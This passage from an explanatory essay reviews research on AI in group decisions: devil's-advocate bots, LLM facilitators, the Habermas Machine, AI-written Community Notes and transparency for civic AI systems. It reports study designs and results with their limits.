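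In the experiment, 350 people in 120 groups, usually of three, predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone. The group then saw a prediction from a separate AI and discussed the case. Members could revise their predictions before a majority vote. In some groups, the devil's advocate argued against the AI's prediction, and in others it argued against the majority's first view. It either posted three questions at the start of the discussion or replied to members throughout.

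The version that argued against the AI and replied throughout was the only one of the four that made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about six or seven percentage points if groups were otherwise right 60% of the time. With four versions tested, one result just inside the usual significance threshold (p = 0.047) could easily be chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups accepted wrong advice. The gain came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the kind of defendant on whom the researchers had deliberately made the AI unreliable.

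This advocate changed the discussion. Members of its groups wrote about 200 more words than members of groups without an advocate, and rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful. They also rated their own performance lowest of any condition, although their groups were the most accurate. As with the graphs of an AI's reasons, a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen a worse design.

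### Getting private facts into the discussion

The committee needed E's knowledge more than an argument. Psychologists study this problem with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has some facts that the others lack, and the group must combine these facts to find the best option. Groups often fail because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. The best city had six more good points than bad ones and the runner-up had two more, but the facts each member had made the runner-up look best. In some groups, GPT-4o acted as a facilitator, encouraging everyone to contribute and keeping track of pros and cons. These groups shared more information but did not choose significantly better. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants, didn't significantly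 improve decisions either.

A later experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a university post. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and posted a message when it judged that one would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for an alternative when members agreed too early. Its only information about the candidates came from what members wrote. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6% of those without it.

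The facilitator worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without a facilitator, 2.3 with a shared one, and 1.9 with private ones. The difference between 1.9 and 1.7 could be due to chance, so sharing more facts doesn't fully explain the gain.

Part of the facilitator's apparent benefit may come from how the researchers counted success. They counted a group as wrong if two members chose the best candidate and one did not, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously. The facilitator may therefore have helped some groups agree on an answer that most members had already found.

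Several differences could explain why this facilitator succeeded and the earlier one did not. It ran on a better model and wrote only at selected moments, whereas the earlier one wrote every 90 seconds. The task was also easier in one respect, because members began with different favourites and so had a reason to discuss what they knew. In the city task, everyone's facts favoured the same wrong answer, which is closer to what happens when all members have consulted the same AI.

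Córdova and colleagues tested summaries, nudges and dissent as a package, so their result doesn't show that dissent itself helped. Chiang and colleagues tested dissent separately and found at most a small gain in accuracy. AI dissent has changed discussions more reliably than it has improved decisions. For example, in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added missing arguments to group discussions about AI in healthcare. The discussions covered a wider range of arguments, even when participants knew that the bot was an AI. But the topic has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the bot improved decisions.

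### When an AI speaks for a person

A junior member might prefer to have the AI raise an objection anonymously. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 24 groups in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed the seniors would decide on the junior's bonus. The researchers' instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

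Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell that any of the objections came from a colleague.

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI simply posted counterarguments, and one said this made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But the private channel designed to protect juniors made them feel less safe about speaking up. Their average rating of psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7 with the channel and 4.25 without AI. Some had watched the seniors dismiss their ideas, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

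The size of these effects is uncertain because each half had only twelve juniors. Groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time overall, and neither option was objectively right, so the experiment can't show whether dissent improved decisions. It does give a reason to record where an argument came from, since people may give a colleague's first-hand knowledge too little weight if they think a machine produced it. The record could protect the junior's identity by labelling the objection "from a member", although in a group this small the others might guess who wrote it.

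### The Habermas Machine

Larger groups can't easily hear every member out, but an AI can draft a position for them to vote on. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

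Each member of the group privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members then rank.

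Such an election can choose a draft that few people rank first. Suppose draft A supports letting people vote at 16, B supports this for local elections only, and C opposes any change. Two people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one person ranks B first, but B wins because it beats both A and C by three to two. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the election step contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed.

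In 75 groups, a participant with some training and the promise of a bonus also wrote statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism stage. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They also ranked the revisions above statements that the machine wrote at the same stage without seeing the criticisms, so using the criticisms improved the revisions.

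People's views also moved closer together. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

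These results measure approval and agreement, not accuracy. The machine doesn't check facts, so if all five people believe the same false claim, it can write a statement they all endorse. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

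### What a summary can leave out

To test whether a statement meant to please everyone smooths over minority views, Tessler and colleagues scored how far each text leaned towards either side of the question. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the revised statements the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share, apparently because they had criticised the first draft.

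This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But the scores measure which side a text takes, so a statement can score well while omitting the minority's best reason. For example, a summary of the youth club debate might say that most members favoured ending the grant but some valued the club. This would represent E's position fairly but leave out the repairs. Members' own views also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

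Ordinary language models do worse than the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising 3,000 opinions collected on ten public questions. The models consistently under-represented minority views. A program trained on 3,600 human judgements scored the summaries, but when tested on another 900 judgements, its scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48. That makes the ranking of individual models uncertain, but is less of a problem for a pattern found across so many models.

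*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the wording people most agree with may miss the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. A statement can give a fair account, but readers can verify that it does only if they can also see the original opinions.

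Another option is to show the disagreement directly. Pol.is, an online consultation tool, has people vote on each other's short statements and maps them into groups that vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this map of opinion with the Habermas Machine's single statement. A map is less useful to a committee that has to agree on a text, but it makes a minority harder to overlook.

### Community Notes

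Community Notes applies a similar idea to public claims. Users of the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

The system learns people's leanings from their past ratings. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

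average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The last term accounts for support that comes from only one side, and the note's helpfulness is the remaining support. Suppose that 30 raters lean one way (+1), ten lean the other (−1), and the first two terms are zero. If all 30 approve of a note and all ten reject it, its average rating is 75%, but the best fit gives it a helpfulness of 0.5 and a leaning of 0.5. If 70% of each side approve of another note, its helpfulness is 0.7 and its leaning is zero. The second note is rated more helpful, even though its average rating is lower.

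In 2025, X began to let AI programs write notes as well. People still rate these notes, which have to pass the same test as notes written by people. This is a reasonable division of work because it keeps the AI's part visible and leaves the decision with people. But the test measures agreement across a political divide, so it can't detect an error that both sides share. A model that writes persuasively may earn good ratings from both sides for a note that is wrong.

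The number of AI notes that pass is therefore a poor measure of success. A better test would have independent fact-checkers compare AI-written and human-written notes on similar posts, and would record how quickly each note appeared. It would also check whether volunteers can keep up, because programs can write notes much faster than people can read them. If raters ask a chatbot whether a note is correct, their ratings may also repeat the error of the model that wrote it.

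### What public bodies can publish

People affected by a decision usually take no part in the discussion. For example, a council might use AI to decide which benefit claims to investigate, and a claimant would see only a letter saying that their payments had stopped.

The council could publish the system's purpose, the data it uses, the supplier's rights over that data and the plans for testing the system. It could also publish how people use the system. Suppose officials overrode 1% of its recommendations, but half of the claimants who appealed won. That would be a good reason to ask whether officials were really checking the recommendations. It wouldn't prove that half the decisions were wrong, because people who appeal are not typical.

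Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, draw on an older distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is only nominal if a public body releases thousands of pages that nobody affected can understand or use. Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful only if an organisation can produce it, it relates to people's lives and it helps them act. For a claimant, a letter stating which income figure the system used and how to correct it would be more useful than the program's code.

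Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether such information leads to more corrections. It does give an example of people acting on information together. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could not easily warn each other about bad employers until a tool called Turkopticon let them do so and find better jobs.

Public bodies that use AI to run consultations could document that too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a sample "system card" for the Habermas Machine, which explains what the system does and warns that the system doesn't inform participants about the issue. The card would help citizens understand the process, but someone whose view the system had left out would also need a way to get the group statement changed.

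### The cost of being visible

People who know that others will read their reasons may write what sounds defensible rather than what they think. A committee member with a well-founded suspicion might leave it out because they can't yet support it, and a junior member might copy the chair's view. The record could then make people look independent when they had conformed before writing anything. Once a first judgement is on record, changing it can also look like weakness.

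A committee can reduce this pressure by collecting members' first judgements privately and revealing them together, without names. Members can then discuss the reasons before anyone knows who wrote them. But an anonymous record makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, and a public body may have to name its decision makers. The body could leave names out of the discussion and add them to the final record, although members who expect this may still write cautiously.

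Keeping records also takes time. If five members each spend six minutes writing down their judgements and reasons, one case takes half an hour of their combined time, and fifty cases take 25 hours. That is easy to justify for a decision about someone's income, but not for choosing a meeting room. A committee could keep full records for decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, and check a random sample of the rest.

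An AI could take over some of this work. *Towards Group Decision Support with LLM-based Meeting Analysis* describes a system that reads meeting transcripts, lists the options and tracks how the decision developed. Its creators evaluated it in case studies, which can't show whether groups with such records decide better. If members consult a chatbot before the meeting, the transcript also won't include what they thought beforehand or show which of their arguments came from the chatbot. Members would still have to write those things down themselves.
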